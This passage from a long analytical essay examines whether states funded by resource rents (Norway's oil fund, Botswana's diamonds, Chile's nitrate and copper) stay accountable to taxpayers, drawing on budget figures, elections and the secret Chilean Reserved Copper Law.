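Withdrawals from the oil fund paid for only 3% of public spending in 2001, according to Blöchliger and Jin, compared with more than a quarter in the latest budgets. The low starting point slightly exaggerates the rise. Parliament set up the fund in 1990, but the state made its first deposit in 1996 because it had no budget surplus until then. Before that, Norway had used oil income to cover deficits without passing it through a fund.

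The increase comes mainly from the fund's growth. Its projected value at the start of 2026 was more than double its value six years earlier. The government exceeded the fiscal rule's norm during the pandemic in 2020, but its withdrawals for 2024 to 2026 came to 2.6% to 2.8% of the fund a year. When the fund grows faster than the economy, a fixed percentage of it pays for a growing share of the budget, even if ministers obey the rule. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) reported that the government proposed to withdraw NOK 608.4 billion, or 2.7% of the fund, for 2027. With savings of $370,000 per resident, that is about $10,000 per person a year.

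The economist Martin Bech Holte set off a public argument in 2025 with his bestselling book *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The Country That Became Too Rich"). He argued that easy money had made the state wasteful and weakened the incentive to work. The OECD survey supports parts of his argument. Blöchliger and Jin report that public spending as a share of mainland GDP is the highest in the OECD, and that Norway keeps building transport projects whose costs exceed their benefits. About 14% of working-age people receive disability benefits, and employment among people aged 25 to 54 has fallen from around 86% to 83% in 15 years. But employment is unusually high among the young and the old, which is evidence against a general loss of interest in work.

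Blöchliger and Jin want a limit on spending in addition to the limit on withdrawals from Norway's oil fund. Norway is almost alone in the OECD in budgeting only one year ahead. Sweden sets a spending ceiling three years in advance, and its parliament can reallocate money only within that ceiling. The Norwegian rule controls how much money leaves the fund but does not make anyone justify how that money is spent. It also gives politicians more to spend when share prices rise, which has nothing to do with what the country can produce.

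Reliance on the fund also exposes public services to financial markets. In 2025 the fund fell from above NOK 20,000 billion in February to just under NOK 18,000 billion in April, a loss about as large as a year's central government spending, before it recovered. The fiscal guideline lets the government adjust slowly to such changes, so a brief fall does little harm, but a lasting one would force it to cut spending or raise taxes. Skard (2026), in *Vi er feite, og slankekuren starter snart* ("We are fat, and the diet starts soon"), cites a finance ministry estimate that budgets for 2028 to 2030 will be NOK 8 billion short, which is less than half a percent of annual spending. The longer outlook is more serious. Blöchliger and Jin expect that, if policy does not change, the fund will peak in 2033 and shrink from around 400% of GDP in 2025 to about 110% by 2060, which would leave the state more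 dependent on its taxpayers than it is now.

### Has government become less accountable?

Norway shows little sign that a smaller need for taxes has loosened citizens' hold on government. The most direct evidence is that voters removed governing coalitions in 2005, 2013 and 2021, years when withdrawals from the fund were growing. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which relies largely on expert judgments, ranked Norway first in every edition from 2010 through 2024. Norway's score on Transparency International's index of perceived corruption fell from 84 to 81 out of 100 between 2023 and 2024 but remained among the best in the world.

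Parliament still has real power over the budget. In December 2025, two of the four parties negotiating with Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre's minority government refused to back its proposal. *Støre averted a budget ‘crisis’* (Norway's News in English, 2025) describes how Støre had to turn from crises abroad to resolve this one. A year later, Labour and its partners agreed on a budget for 2027 that differed from the government's draft in many details. For example, the government had wanted to lower the social security contribution, which people pay on their income, by 0.2 percentage points, but the agreement lowered it by only 0.1.

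How the parties reached that agreement fits a milder version of the worry about rents. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026), they took an extra NOK 7.4 billion from the fund, about three times the NOK 2.5 billion they gained from the smaller cut in contributions. The money went toward hospitals, local government, public transport and dental care for people over 75, among other things. Each party could get something for its voters with less argument over whose taxes to raise or whose program to cut than in a country without a fund, and the total withdrawal still came to only about 2.7% of the fund.

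Norway's energy policy has changed in a similar way. Mehlum and colleagues wrote in 2011 that less democratic oil exporters often won over influential groups with cheap gasoline while neglecting health care, whereas Norway had expensive gasoline and good hospitals. The agreement for 2027 cut the price of diesel by NOK 1.25 a liter including value-added tax, and the state now also protects households from high electricity prices. Energy subsidies cost around NOK 25 billion in 2026, or more than 1% of public spending. Many European governments without oil wealth did the same after 2022, so oil can't be the whole explanation, but it makes such promises easier for Norway to fund.

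Oil wealth has also affected what citizens expect of their government. In *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, Listhaug (2005) studied a period when trust in politicians was falling. Many voters thought the government was spending too little of the oil money, and their dissatisfaction most likely contributed to the fall. Listhaug calls the oil fund "a fast growing cake that voters cannot eat" and considers the Norwegian problem a mild form of the resource curse.

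This is almost the opposite of what rentier-state theory predicts, since Norwegians receive much more in public spending than they pay in tax. Government spending was 61% of mainland GDP in 2025, about 20 percentage points more than non-petroleum taxes. Ross found evidence that people weigh taxes against services, so this gap should have made Norwegians less demanding. The voters Listhaug studied knew that the state was holding a large sum on their behalf, and they seem to have judged politicians by what it could have bought.

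If so, public money can attract scrutiny even when it doesn't come from anyone's paycheck, provided people know how much there is and believe it belongs to them. Norway met both conditions. Its law made oil and gas common property before production began, and the government publishes the value of the fund. But falling trust doesn't establish strong accountability, because voters who want a government to spend more may not look closely at whether it spends well. The OECD's complaints about wasteful projects suggest that Norwegians could look more closely. Norwegian municipalities, some of which have large incomes from hydropower, offer a better test of whether voters scrutinize such money than the country as a whole.

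The share of Norwegian government spending funded by oil money has risen from 3% to about 27% in 25 years, still far below the three quarters that would make Norway a near-total rent state. The government stayed accountable to parliament as its need for taxes fell, but it could never do without them, so this evidence doesn't show what would happen if it relied on oil money much more heavily.

### Democracy, the civil service and taxes all came before oil

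Norway had elected governments, capable officials and broad taxes when the oil arrived, and it has kept all of them. Its record therefore cannot show which of them protected accountable government. *Escaping the Resource Curse and the Dutch Disease* (Røed Larsen 2004) uses Denmark and Sweden to estimate how Norway's economy would have grown without oil, because the countries are so similar. The comparison is less useful for politics because Denmark and Sweden had the same protections and also remained accountable. It suggests that oil did not undo Norwegian democracy, but it does not explain why.

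The case for democracy is that by 1969, farmers, workers and people in distant regions all had parties in parliament that could resist any narrow group trying to take the oil rents. Mehlum and colleagues explain that the right to vote had spread just as Norway was industrializing with hydropower, and that industry produced a strong labor movement. That movement also had an interest in spreading the benefits widely.

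Democracy can also explain the high taxes. If oil brings in enough money either to cut everyone's tax bill by 10% or to improve schools and hospitals, the tax cut would save NOK 50,000 for someone who pays NOK 500,000 in tax. Someone who pays NOK 100,000 would save only NOK 10,000 and might value the better services more. Mehlum and colleagues argue that a majority has reason to prefer the services because most people earn less than the average income. Blöchliger and Jin conclude that Norway did use its oil money mainly to expand public programs, although Statistics Norway's figures show that taxes also fell somewhat. On this account, broad taxation was a result of democratic control, because voters kept the taxes to get the services that taxes and oil together could fund.

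A capable civil service and independent courts may have mattered more in the first years. Officials had to work out how much foreign oil companies were earning, tax away most of the profit without driving them off, and account for the money. Røed Larsen credits proper monitoring, effective courts, open government and social norms with limiting attempts to gain private advantage from the oil, though he admits some of his explanation is guesswork. Mehlum and colleagues offer broader evidence that resources tend to help growth in countries with good institutions and harm it in countries with bad ones. But economic growth does not show that a government answers to its citizens.

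The skill of Norway's civil service may not fully explain why the country managed its oil well. Gylfason notes that the same state managed its fisheries badly, subsidizing an inefficient industry partly to keep people living in the north. He suggests that oil was easier because officials could design the system before anyone had a stake in it, whereas fishing already had established interests to protect.

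The argument that the tax base kept Norway accountable is that bargaining over taxes never stopped. Governments have had to ask for mainland taxes every year of the oil age, and parliament has debated them every autumn. Employers, unions and wage earners therefore kept the leverage that comes from supplying most of the budget. Norway also kept a tax on net wealth, which few OECD countries still have, so its experience lends little support to Dunning's idea that rents protect democracy by sparing the rich from taxation.

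But the evidence that taxpayers used this leverage is incomplete. They did not hold down public spending, which rose to the highest level in the OECD relative to mainland GDP, and Listhaug's dissatisfied voters wanted more of it. The government's openness about oil also came partly from laws and habits that predated it. Broad taxation may have reinforced Norwegian democracy, but its effect cannot be isolated using Norway's history alone. A better test would be a country that had elections before the resource money arrived but where few people paid income tax.

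## Botswana stayed democratic on diamond revenue

Botswana is the hardest of the three usual examples to reconcile with the argument that resource-rich democracies stayed accountable because most income still came from taxed work. Between the mid-1980s and 2000, taxes on its residents supplied only about a tenth of government revenue. The country still held regular elections, its courts sometimes ruled against the government, and the army never seized power.

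Some tax bargaining took place in Botswana under colonial rule. Ndlovu (2016), in *Fiscal Histories of Sub-Saharan Africa*, describes how Britain taxed Africans by the hut from 1899 and paid chiefs a tenth of what they collected. In 1939 the head of the colonial administration proposed a graded tax, which would take more from people with higher incomes. The African Advisory Council, where chiefs and other representatives met officials, rejected it. The administration introduced the tax only in 1949, after long consultation, and in 1954 the council blocked an income tax on African traders. Taxpayers won concessions this way, but they did not gain the vote.

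Botswana became independent in 1966, with votes for all adults. Foreign aid dominated its budget until the 1970s, according to the World Bank's *Botswana's Success*, and then diamond mining grew rapidly. The new democracy therefore didn't have to fund itself mainly by taxing its residents before mineral revenue arrived.

### Sixty years of government revenue

The state owns the main diamond company, Debswana, jointly with the mining group De Beers. The state receives royalties, profits tax and dividends. Mupimpila's *Economic development of Botswana* cites an estimate that these gave the state 65% to 70% of Debswana's profits after a 1975 agreement.

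The table's figures for 1980 to 2000 come from Mupimpila, and those for 2016 from Ndlovu. The last row is the budget for the year starting in April 2026, as summarized by the accounting firm KPMG (2026).

| Share of revenue, % | Minerals | Customs union | Non-mineral income tax | Sales tax or VAT | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 19 | 38 | 33 | – | 11 |
| 1990 | 54 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 24 |
| 2000 | 59 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
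| 2016 | 35 | 24 | 21 | 12 | 7 |
| 2026/27 | 16 | 35 | 26 | 20 | 4 |

The income tax figure for 1980 looks high, since the share had fallen to 8% by 1985. The 1980 figure may include some tax from mining companies. Estimates of the diamond peak also differ. Motsatsi (2018), in *Analysis of Tax Performance in Botswana*, puts mining's share at 70% in 1995/96, whereas Mupimpila puts it at 47% in 1995. Much of the gap arises because Motsatsi leaves out non-tax revenue, which was a quarter of the total that year.

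Taxes on work were even smaller than the table suggests, because non-mineral income tax includes the tax on banks, shops and other companies. Income tax on wages therefore supplied less than 7% of revenue in 2000, though wage earners also paid sales tax.

Income tax was also light, and many people paid none. Under mid-2010s rates, someone earning up to 36,000 pula a year (then about $3,500) owed nothing, which exempted many small farmers and informal traders. Someone earning 100,000 pula owed 5,300 pula, or 5.3%. The government did not require everyone with taxable income above the threshold to register and file a return until 2011. Ndlovu thinks that diamond money slowed tax reform and that the government took major steps to broaden the tax base only after the 2008 global recession cut mineral revenue.

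### Customs money and the threshold for a rent state

Customs revenue does little to support the argument. Batswana, the people of Botswana, pay duties on imported goods, but the money reaches their government through the Southern African Customs Union, which also includes South Africa, Namibia, Lesotho and Eswatini. The members pool their customs and excise duties. Under the current agreement, they divide customs duties according to each country's share of trade within the union and most excise according to its share of the union's GDP, with a small part favoring poorer members.

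Botswana gets more out of this pool than it pays in, as the OECD's *Non-tax revenue trends in Africa* explains. The revenue depends heavily on how much South Africans import and on tariffs that South Africa largely sets. Batswana also have little power to withhold the money. If traders in Botswana evaded P1 million of import duty, the pool would lose P1 million, but Botswana would lose only its share of that.

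Whether Botswana was ever a near-total rent state depends on which revenue counts as rent. Minerals alone provided less than three quarters of revenue in every year Mupimpila reports. Adding non-tax revenue and grants brings the total to about 78% in 1985 and 1990, and to 73% or 74% in 1995 and 2000. These figures are upper limits, since non-tax revenue includes ordinary fees as well as income from foreign reserves that diamonds helped build. With customs revenue included, the total was around 90% throughout, which puts Botswana above the three-quarters threshold for well over ten years. Without customs revenue, the total stayed close to the threshold.

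### Accountability or tolerant dominance?

The Botswana Democratic Party (BDP) won all twelve elections from 1965 to 2019. Three presidents in succession stepped down before their terms ended and handed over to the vice presidents they had chosen, who could then run as incumbents. The party also benefited from a voting system that gives each district's seat to the leading candidate. In 2014 it won 37 of 57 elected seats with less than half the vote.

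Some checks on the government worked even when diamond revenue was highest. In 1992 Botswana's highest court upheld a ruling in favor of Unity Dow, a lawyer who had challenged a law denying citizenship to the children of women married to foreigners. The same year the vice president resigned after a commission of inquiry investigated illegal land deals. Private newspapers criticized ministers, though the state ran the main broadcasters.

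The government could also be harsh with critics. Times Higher Education's *Diamonds, Dispossession and Democracy in Botswana* recounts how the government expelled the political scientist Kenneth Good, then 72, after a seminar on the president's power to choose a successor. Three emergency High Court hearings did not prevent his expulsion. In his book on the country, as summarized on Pocketbook's *Diamonds, Dispossession and Democracy in Botswana*, Good accepts that observers judged elections free on polling day but blames a powerful presidency and a dominant party for arrogance and corruption.

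Citizens could see much of what happened to the diamond money, but they did not necessarily act on it. In 1994 the government adopted a Sustainable Budget Index, which divides everyday spending by non-mineral revenue. An index above one means the state is paying for consumption by using up mineral wealth or borrowing. Mupimpila reports that the index stayed above one every year from 1994 to 2001. The BDP still won the 1994 and 1999 elections.

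One reading of this record is that Botswana was accountable all along, and voters kept the BDP because it governed well. They had good reason to keep it, since income per person grew by an average of 7% a year from 1966 to 1999, according to the World Bank. If that reading is right, Botswana contradicts the claim that a government answers to its people only if it needs their taxes.

On the other reading, the BDP tolerated elections because it expected to win them, and diamond revenue helped it win by paying for schools, clinics and public jobs. Botswana would then not disprove the thesis, since nobody knows whether the party would have given up power while that revenue was coming in.

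The election of October 2024 partly supports the first reading. The BDP fell from 38 seats to 4. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the count was complete, and Duma Boko of the Umbrella for Democratic Change took office within days. A party that had only pretended to accept elections would probably have resisted the result more. But diamond revenue had already shrunk. CEIC's *Imports textiles and footwear*, a page of Botswana data series, lists mineral revenue of P7.5 billion for 2025, probably meaning the fiscal year that ended that March. Non-mineral income tax brought in P15.5 billion, about twice as much.

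Botswana therefore fails the test for a precedent. Incumbents lost and left office, but not in the years when the state relied mostly on outside income. Its courts, newspapers and competitive elections did survive those years, even though taxpayers contributed very little. Their survival seriously weakens the claim that accountability as a whole depends on taxed work, but not the narrower claim that rents help incumbents stay in power.

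### Cattle owners, public employees and Dunning's explanation

A defender of the argument can reply that the non-resource economy mattered in Botswana even though it paid little tax. At independence beef was the largest sector, at 39% of GDP, and many leading politicians owned large herds. They had wealth that did not come from the state, and they wanted secure property, working courts and access to export markets. *The Absence of Inter-Group Violence in Botswana* (2019) notes that many observers credit such shared interests among the elite for the country's stability.

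Botswana's cattle owners had independent livelihoods, but the state hardly needed them as taxpayers. Motsatsi found that changes in agricultural output had no effect on tax revenue between 1994 and 2014. The cattle owners had influence because they ran the governing party. They could restrain a president who threatened property, but they had less reason to protect poor voters or welcome an opposition victory.

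Public employment raises a different difficulty because the state became a major employer and diamonds paid for much of its wage bill, so its employees did not have an income independent of the government. Depending on the state for a salary evidently did not stop people from opposing the government, at least where unions were legal and the ballot was secret. In 2011, after a pay freeze that followed the global recession, public workers went on strike for about two months. Their union federation then encouraged opposition parties to form the alliance that won in 2024.

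*Rentier Democracy in Comparative Perspective* (Dunning 2008) uses Botswana as one of four further tests of the theory that rents can protect democracy by sparing the rich from taxation. Parts of Botswana's history fit the theory well. The country was very unequal, and Pouokam cites research that inequality peaked in the 1970s, as diamonds were replacing cattle at the center of the economy. Diamond money then let governments build schools and clinics without heavily taxing large herds. Wealthy cattle owners had little to fear from a poor majority's votes, so they had little reason to support a coup.

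Dunning's model fits other parts of the case less well. Botswana's non-resource economy was small, so diamond revenue could save the rich little in tax, and the model could just as easily predict a coup. Botswana also had no army at independence and created one only in 1977, which more simply explains why nobody staged a coup in the first decade. Large cattle owners already governed through the BDP, so they did not need diamonds to protect them from a party of the poor.

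Even so, Dunning's theory explains light taxation alongside regular elections better than tax bargaining theory does. If government revenue was about 40% of GDP in 2000, close to its historical high, non-mineral income tax and sales tax together came to only about 4% of GDP. Tax bargaining theory does not easily explain why a government that collected so little from its people would keep holding elections it could lose.

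### The diamond slump

The global diamond market slumped in 2024, and competition from lab-grown diamonds made a full recovery doubtful. In February 2026 the finance minister, Ndaba Gaolathe, told parliament that mineral revenue for 2025/26 would be P12.1 billion instead of the P15.8 billion originally budgeted, as the government-owned Daily News reported. The deficit would exceed P25 billion.

The slump also reduced revenue from other taxes. Gaolathe cut the forecast for non-mineral income tax by P2.7 billion, to P16.3 billion, though higher VAT partly offset this. Shops, transport firms and builders depend on money that diamonds bring into the country, so Botswana's non-resource economy gives the state only limited protection when the diamond market slumps.

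The government mostly borrowed to cover the gap. *Debt Crisis Govt Borrowing Surpasses P56 Billion* (Kgosimore, 2026) reports that domestic debt rose from P27.2 billion to P56.1 billion, while foreign debt rose from P16.4 billion in 2022/23 to P27.9 billion in 2025/26. The government had almost no savings left to use instead. PwC's *Botswana Budget 2026/27* puts the Government Investment Account, the state's main reserve, at P2.9 billion, enough to cover about ten days of planned spending.

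In February, the government forecast a deficit of P26.4 billion, or 8.9% of GDP, for 2026/27. By September, the estimate had fallen to P9.3 billion, or 3.1%, according to *Deficit narrows sharply as economy finds its footing* (Timothy, 2026). *Botswana sharply reduces budget deficit forecast on revenue boost from central bank* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the change to unexpectedly high revenue from the central bank and limits on spending. Like diamond revenue, central bank profits give the government money without taxpayers' consent.

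Diamond production was recovering by then as well. *Botswana raises growth forecast as diamond market recovers* (Masendu, 2026) reports that the government raised its 2026 economic growth forecast from 3.1% to 3.8%. But *Botswana faces painful choices as debt mounts* (Monnaatlala, 2026) reports that the top civil servant at the finance ministry said the government could no longer budget as though its old revenue would return. The ministry is targeting a deficit of 4.2% of GDP for 2027/28, and other ministries will have to scale back their spending plans to meet it.

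### What happens when a rent-funded democracy starts taxing

Tax bargaining theory predicts that a government in this position will have to offer taxpayers something in return, such as better services, a say over tax law or more control over spending. But in Dunning's model, as rents shrink, the majority has to raise taxes on the rich or give up services, and the rich become less willing to put up with democracy.

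Botswana has begun to tax more. Non-mineral income tax and VAT come to about 12% of GDP in the 2026/27 budget, roughly three times their level in 2000. According to *Botswana's Tax Overhaul* (Lute 2026), the company tax rate rose from 22% to 24.5% in July 2026. The government also planned to start charging VAT on some goods that had been free of it.

The government's plans for personal income tax changed in a way that looks like bargaining. In 2025 it proposed raising the top rate, which then applied to income above P156,000, by 1.5 percentage points. Someone earning P300,000 would have paid another P2,160 a year. The government later proposed an extra 2.5 points only on income above P400,000, after what Gaolathe called "further reflection and consultation" (Daily News). Someone earning P300,000 would now pay no extra tax, while someone earning P1 million would pay an extra P15,000 instead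 of P12,660.

Companies also kept some tax privileges. Mmegi, a private newspaper, had reported a plan to raise the rate for firms in Botswana's international financial center from 15% to 17.5%. Lute explains that under the new law these firms still pay 15% on their approved business, and manufacturers keep a 15% rate until their existing approvals expire. Under Dunning's model, we would expect people with money to apply pressure, but so far they have done so through ordinary lobbying over rates.

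The government has also asked for people's cooperation. In 2026 it held its first Tax Pitso, a public assembly on tax reform, where one speaker told citizens to "move from partial compliance to full compliance", according to The Tswana Times. In November, after sessions for young people and local authorities, it held another assembly with businesses and civic groups on the coming budget. *Budget Pitso Paves Path to Economic Recovery* (Mosojane, 2026) reports that Gaolathe called the budget paper a tool for dialogue about how the government uses scarce public money. Public assemblies are an old Tswana custom, so the need for taxes did not create them. New powers over spending for parliament or the auditors would be stronger evidence, but the tax changes of 2026 did not include any.

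The change of government came before these tax increases, so it cannot be a reaction to them. It fits better with Ross's finding that people demand more of a government when it gives them less for what they pay. By November 2026 unemployment was still 27.3%, and 39.8% among young people.

A similar but smaller sequence followed the 2008 recession. The government raised VAT from 10% to 12% in 2010 and froze public-sector pay, the strike followed in 2011, and in 2014 the BDP's share of the vote fell below half for the first time. But the party had also split in 2010, and it recovered to just over half the vote in 2019, so tighter public finances explain at most part of its decline. The next election is due in 2029, and by then Boko's government will probably depend on voters' taxes more than any government has since independence.

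## Chile's nitrate and copper revenue, and the military's share

Botswana's governments taxed lightly because diamonds brought in so much revenue. Chile had done much the same a century earlier with sodium nitrate, a mineral used as fertilizer and in explosives. It took the main deposits from Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific (1879–1883) and charged a fixed duty on every 100 kilograms exported. Foreigners used the nitrate and owned many of the mines, so few Chileans felt the tax.

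### Nitrate duties replace other taxes

Before the nitrate money arrived, Chile was better at collecting taxes than most of its neighbors. In *The politics of direct taxation in Chile, 1870s-1890s*, Nazer Ahumada and Llorca-Jaña describe a land tax based on a national register of farms and two taxes introduced in 1879, when the government was short of money and going to war. One took 1% to 8% of inheritances. The other took 0.3% of the value of financial assets and expensive city property, and 3% of salaries above a threshold. Public servants paid about two thirds of the salary tax because the state knew what they earned, while many private employees escaped it by claiming that their contracts were daily or weekly.

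Congress soon dismantled this system. It ended the tax on salaries in 1884, after a former finance minister argued that nitrate was bringing in plenty of revenue. It transferred business license fees to local councils in 1888, abolished the inheritance tax in 1891 and gave the councils the land tax in 1892. Justiniano Sotomayor, finance minister in 1889, warned that nitrate income could be seriously disrupted but still argued for repealing direct taxes. By 1895 the central government collected no direct taxes.

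The table shows where the central government's money came from, leaving out some minor sources. The figures are from Bowman and Wallerstein's *La caída de Balmaceda y las finanzas públicas en Chile* (1982).

| Share of all receipts, % | Export duties | Import duties | Internal taxes | State railways | Loans and new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1878 | 2.5 | 41.3 | 26.4 | 21.1 | 0.6 |
| 1890 | 40.5 | 27.0 | 3.3 | 13.1 | 9.1 |
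| 1894 | 52.2 | 18.9 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| 1909 | 44.0 | 25.4 | 1.6 | 17.3 | 5.7 |
| 1919 | 16.2 | 23.2 | 14.6 | 33.8 | 0 |
| 1924 | 21.0 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 18.8 | 28.3 |

The railway figures don't subtract the cost of running the trains, and the government had to repay its loans. Excluding railway earnings and loans, export duties made up 68% of revenue in 1894 and usually between half and three fifths over the next two decades. Chile therefore never reached the three quarters that would have made it a near-total rent state. Most of the rest came from import duties, which Chileans paid through the price of imported goods but which a wage earner could hardly withhold.

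Chile's economy outside the resource sector was large enough to tax more heavily. Sabaté and Peres-Cajías (2020), in *Linking war, natural resources and public revenues*, cite estimates that taxes on the resource sector rose from 4% of its output in the 1870s to an average of 20% between 1880 and 1919, while taxes on the rest of the economy fell from 7% to 4.5% of its output. Resource taxes exceeded 5% of GDP in the early 1890s, so at a rate of 20% the sector would have been about a quarter of the economy. Sabaté and Peres-Cajías (2025), in *The War of the Pacific and Chilean public revenues*, conclude that the shift away from other taxes was deliberate.

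### Parliamentary government without direct taxes

Congress and President José Manuel Balmaceda, who took office in 1886, fought over who controlled the state and its new wealth. Balmaceda spent heavily on public works and schools, and he interfered in elections as earlier presidents had done. When Congress would not pass a budget for 1891, he kept the previous year's budget in force. Congress rebelled with the navy's support, seized the nitrate ports and used the duties to pay for an army. Congress had won by September, and Balmaceda had killed himself. Taxpayers' cooperation hardly mattered, because whoever held a few northern ports could collect the duties.

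Congress dominated government for the next three decades. Cabinets needed its support and often lasted only a few months, but presidents served their terms and left office. Only literate men could vote, and many sold their votes. In the 1920 presidential election, fewer than one Chilean in twenty took part. Nitrate workers could strike but had little protection when they did. In 1907 the army opened fire on strikers in the port of Iquique and killed hundreds, possibly more.

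Bowman and Wallerstein found little support in the public accounts for the view, held by some historians, that Balmaceda championed a rising industrial class and that his defeat turned an active state into a passive one. Spending per person, measured in sterling, fell by 47% between 1891 and 1893 but almost doubled between 1894 and 1896, mainly because Chile feared a war with Argentina and bought arms. The ministry that Balmaceda created for industry, public works and railways received about 30% of spending under him and 29% in the three years after the civil war. But education, which had received about a tenth of spending in his last years, did not reach that share again until 1911.

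Tax policy did not change direction either. Balmaceda had proposed cutting internal taxes, and his opponents completed the cuts. According to Nazer Ahumada and Llorca-Jaña, his opponents gave taxes to local councils partly to leave him with less money. Congress was using tax cuts to restrain a president, whereas the English Parliament had gained more control over the king in exchange for consenting to taxes.

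Bowman and Wallerstein also discuss an argument by Vergara and Barros that nitrate explains why Chile's elite wanted parliamentary rule. Landowners could leave a strong president alone while the state was small, but once it had large revenues to spend, they wanted a permanent say in how it spent them. If this is right, people can demand control of a government because of the money it has, even when little of that money comes from them. Chile's landowners also fought for their Congress while it was abolishing their taxes, which counts against Boucoyannis's view that elites defend the assemblies where rulers tax them. However, the landowners were defending accountability to a small elite, so their success is weak evidence that a whole population could do the same.

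The arrangement lasted as long as nitrate sold well. The government's receipts fell by 42% between 1918 and 1919, as wartime demand for explosives ended and factories abroad made cheaper synthetic substitutes. In 1924 Chile introduced a new income tax, which brought in 13% of all receipts by 1930. Under tax bargaining theory, Congress should have gained power as the state's need for taxes returned. Instead, army officers intervened in September 1924 and closed Congress, and the constitution of 1925 strengthened the president. The slump and the anger of excluded workers could explain the crisis without reference to taxation.

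### Copper in an economy that paid taxes

Copper replaced nitrate as Chile's main export, but it was never the government's main source of revenue for long. Between 1970 and 2019, resource rents peaked in 2006 at less than a fifth of GDP, so the rest of the economy was always far larger. Those years include Salvador Allende's elected government, the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1990 and three decades of elected governments after it.

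Copper mining made up less than a tenth of Chile's GDP in the 1960s, about a fifth in 2006 and 2007, and roughly a tenth in the early 2020s. Its share of government revenue has varied more, from very roughly a tenth to a fifth in the 1960s to about a third at the height of the boom in 2006 and 2007, a few percent in the mid-2010s, and around a tenth or less in the early 2020s. Taxes on the rest of the economy, mainly value-added tax and income taxes, supplied most of the remainder.

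The state's share of copper revenue has also depended on who mines the copper. By the 2000s private companies, many of them foreign, produced about two thirds of Chile's copper, and the state company Codelco produced the rest. Chile's finance ministry describes a new royalty that took more than four years to get through Congress (Ministerio de Hacienda, 2023). Companies that produce more than 50,000 tonnes a year pay 1% of their copper sales plus 8% to 26% of their mining margin, depending on profitability. The law limits their total tax burden to about 46%, well below the 78% that Norway takes from oil profits. The ministry expected the royalty to raise 0.45% of GDP a year, far too little to replace ordinary taxes.

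Chile's dictatorship also needed taxes from outside mining, and it introduced value-added tax in 1975. Most people worked outside mining under Allende before the coup, under General Augusto Pinochet, and under his elected successors after 1990, so taxed work cannot by itself explain why Chile lost accountable government or regained it. A dictatorship that taxes widely does not, however, refute the argument about taxed work.

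One episode after the return to democracy looks like tax bargaining. In 1990 the new government agreed with part of the opposition to raise company tax from 10% to 15% and value-added tax from 16% to 18%, and used the money for social programs. Chileans had voted Pinochet out before this agreement, so it cannot explain why democracy returned, though it could have helped the new democracy last.

### Dunning on copper and the coup of 1973

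Dunning also tests his theory on Chile, which fits the theory better than Botswana does because Chile's non-resource economy was large as well as unequal. In his account, copper revenue could ease the conflict between a poor majority and the owners of land and factories. When that revenue could no longer pay for what the majority wanted, the conflict worsened and the owners had more reason to support a coup.

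Part of the history fits. The price of copper fell by almost a quarter between 1970 and 1971, just as Allende was raising wages and public spending. His government took over banks and factories and sped up the breakup of large estates. Many property owners feared losing what they had, and many of them welcomed the September 1973 coup.

But redistribution had begun while copper was doing well. President Eduardo Frei Montalva's land reform law was passed in 1967, during several years of high copper prices, so copper rents did not prevent landowners from losing land. Congress had also nationalized the large copper mines in 1971, which increased the rents available to anyone who seized the state. Dunning's theory allows for rents encouraging coups in this way, but that possibility makes the coup harder to use as evidence that rents protect democracy. Runaway inflation, shortages and US hostility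 also weakened Allende's government, and none of these depended on copper revenue having kept taxes low.

### How the Reserved Copper Law worked

The armed forces were one part of the Chilean state that did have its own rent. From 1958 to 2019, Law 13,196, known as the Reserved Copper Law, gave them money from copper to buy weapons. In *Ley Reservada del Cobre*, a defense of the law, Álvarez Cárcamo (2007) traces the idea to 1938, when Congress set aside 90% of the rent from state land in the far south for the military. A 1942 law created a defense council to manage such money and gave it some foreign-exchange income from copper.

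The 1958 law followed a clash with Argentina over Snipe, an uninhabited islet in the far south. Argentine sailors destroyed a Chilean lighthouse there in May, and in August an Argentine destroyer shelled the islet and landed about 80 men, who left after ten days. Chile's Congress then gave the armed forces the proceeds of a 15% tax on copper companies' profits. Foreign investors still owned the large mines, so the tax cost few Chileans anything.

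Civilian governments still controlled the military's money despite the law. Álvarez Cárcamo says that Frei's government illegally withheld copper funds intended for arms, and that $69 million went uninvested. In October 1969 General Roberto Viaux took over the Tacna regiment in Santiago and demanded better pay, new equipment and a different army commander. Álvarez Cárcamo calls Viaux's motives purely professional, but moving tanks to demand a new commander also challenged the elected government.

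Pinochet's dictatorship made the law a much stronger guarantee by amending it in 1976, 1985 and 1987. The full text remained secret until *Ley núm. 20.977* (2016), published in the government gazette, the Diario Oficial, made it public.

1. The central bank set aside 10% of what Codelco earned from selling copper and by-products abroad. This was a share of sales, so Codelco owed it even in a year when it made no profit.
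2. If the 10% came to less than $180 million in a year, the Treasury made up the difference. The minimum rose with American wholesale prices from 1987 and had roughly doubled by 2018.
3. The Treasury divided the money equally among the army, navy and air force and paid it into secret accounts.
4. The defense council authorized each purchase. The money could pay only for weapons and other military equipment and their upkeep. The defense ministry took over the council's role in 2010.
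5. The government ordered spending by secret decree, without the usual advance check by the Comptroller General, the official who reviews whether government acts are legal. The Comptroller could audit the money, but only in secret.
6. The nation's general accounts left the money out, and loans that it repaid did not count toward the government's borrowing limit.

If Codelco exported $1 billion of copper, for example, the levy would bring in $100 million. Before adjusting for inflation, the Treasury would add $80 million, so each service would receive $60 million. If Codelco exported $12 billion, the levy would bring in $1.2 billion, whether or not the services needed more weapons. While the services still owed certain old debts, 45% of any levy revenue above $195 million went to paying them off early, 50% to equipment and 5% to the defense council.

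The military's income from the levy followed the copper price, not a military plan. The levy brought in well over $1 billion a year at the height of the copper boom and somewhat less than $1 billion a year in the mid-2010s. Mining Journal's *Codelco military funding change gets closer* notes that parliament did not oversee the accounts and that the armed forces nominated a member of Codelco's board.

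### Copper money inside and outside the budget

The copper law allows a comparison between two ways of spending money within one state. The ministries of health and education had to ask Congress for their budgets every year. The armed forces had to do the same for salaries and running costs, but not for weapons bought under the law.

In 2015 journalists revealed that army officers and suppliers had used false invoices to divert copper-law money, in a scandal Chileans call Milicogate. Secrecy made the fraud easier because members of Congress and reporters had no published contracts to check the invoices against. The case seems to support the idea that governments guard resource rents less carefully than taxes.

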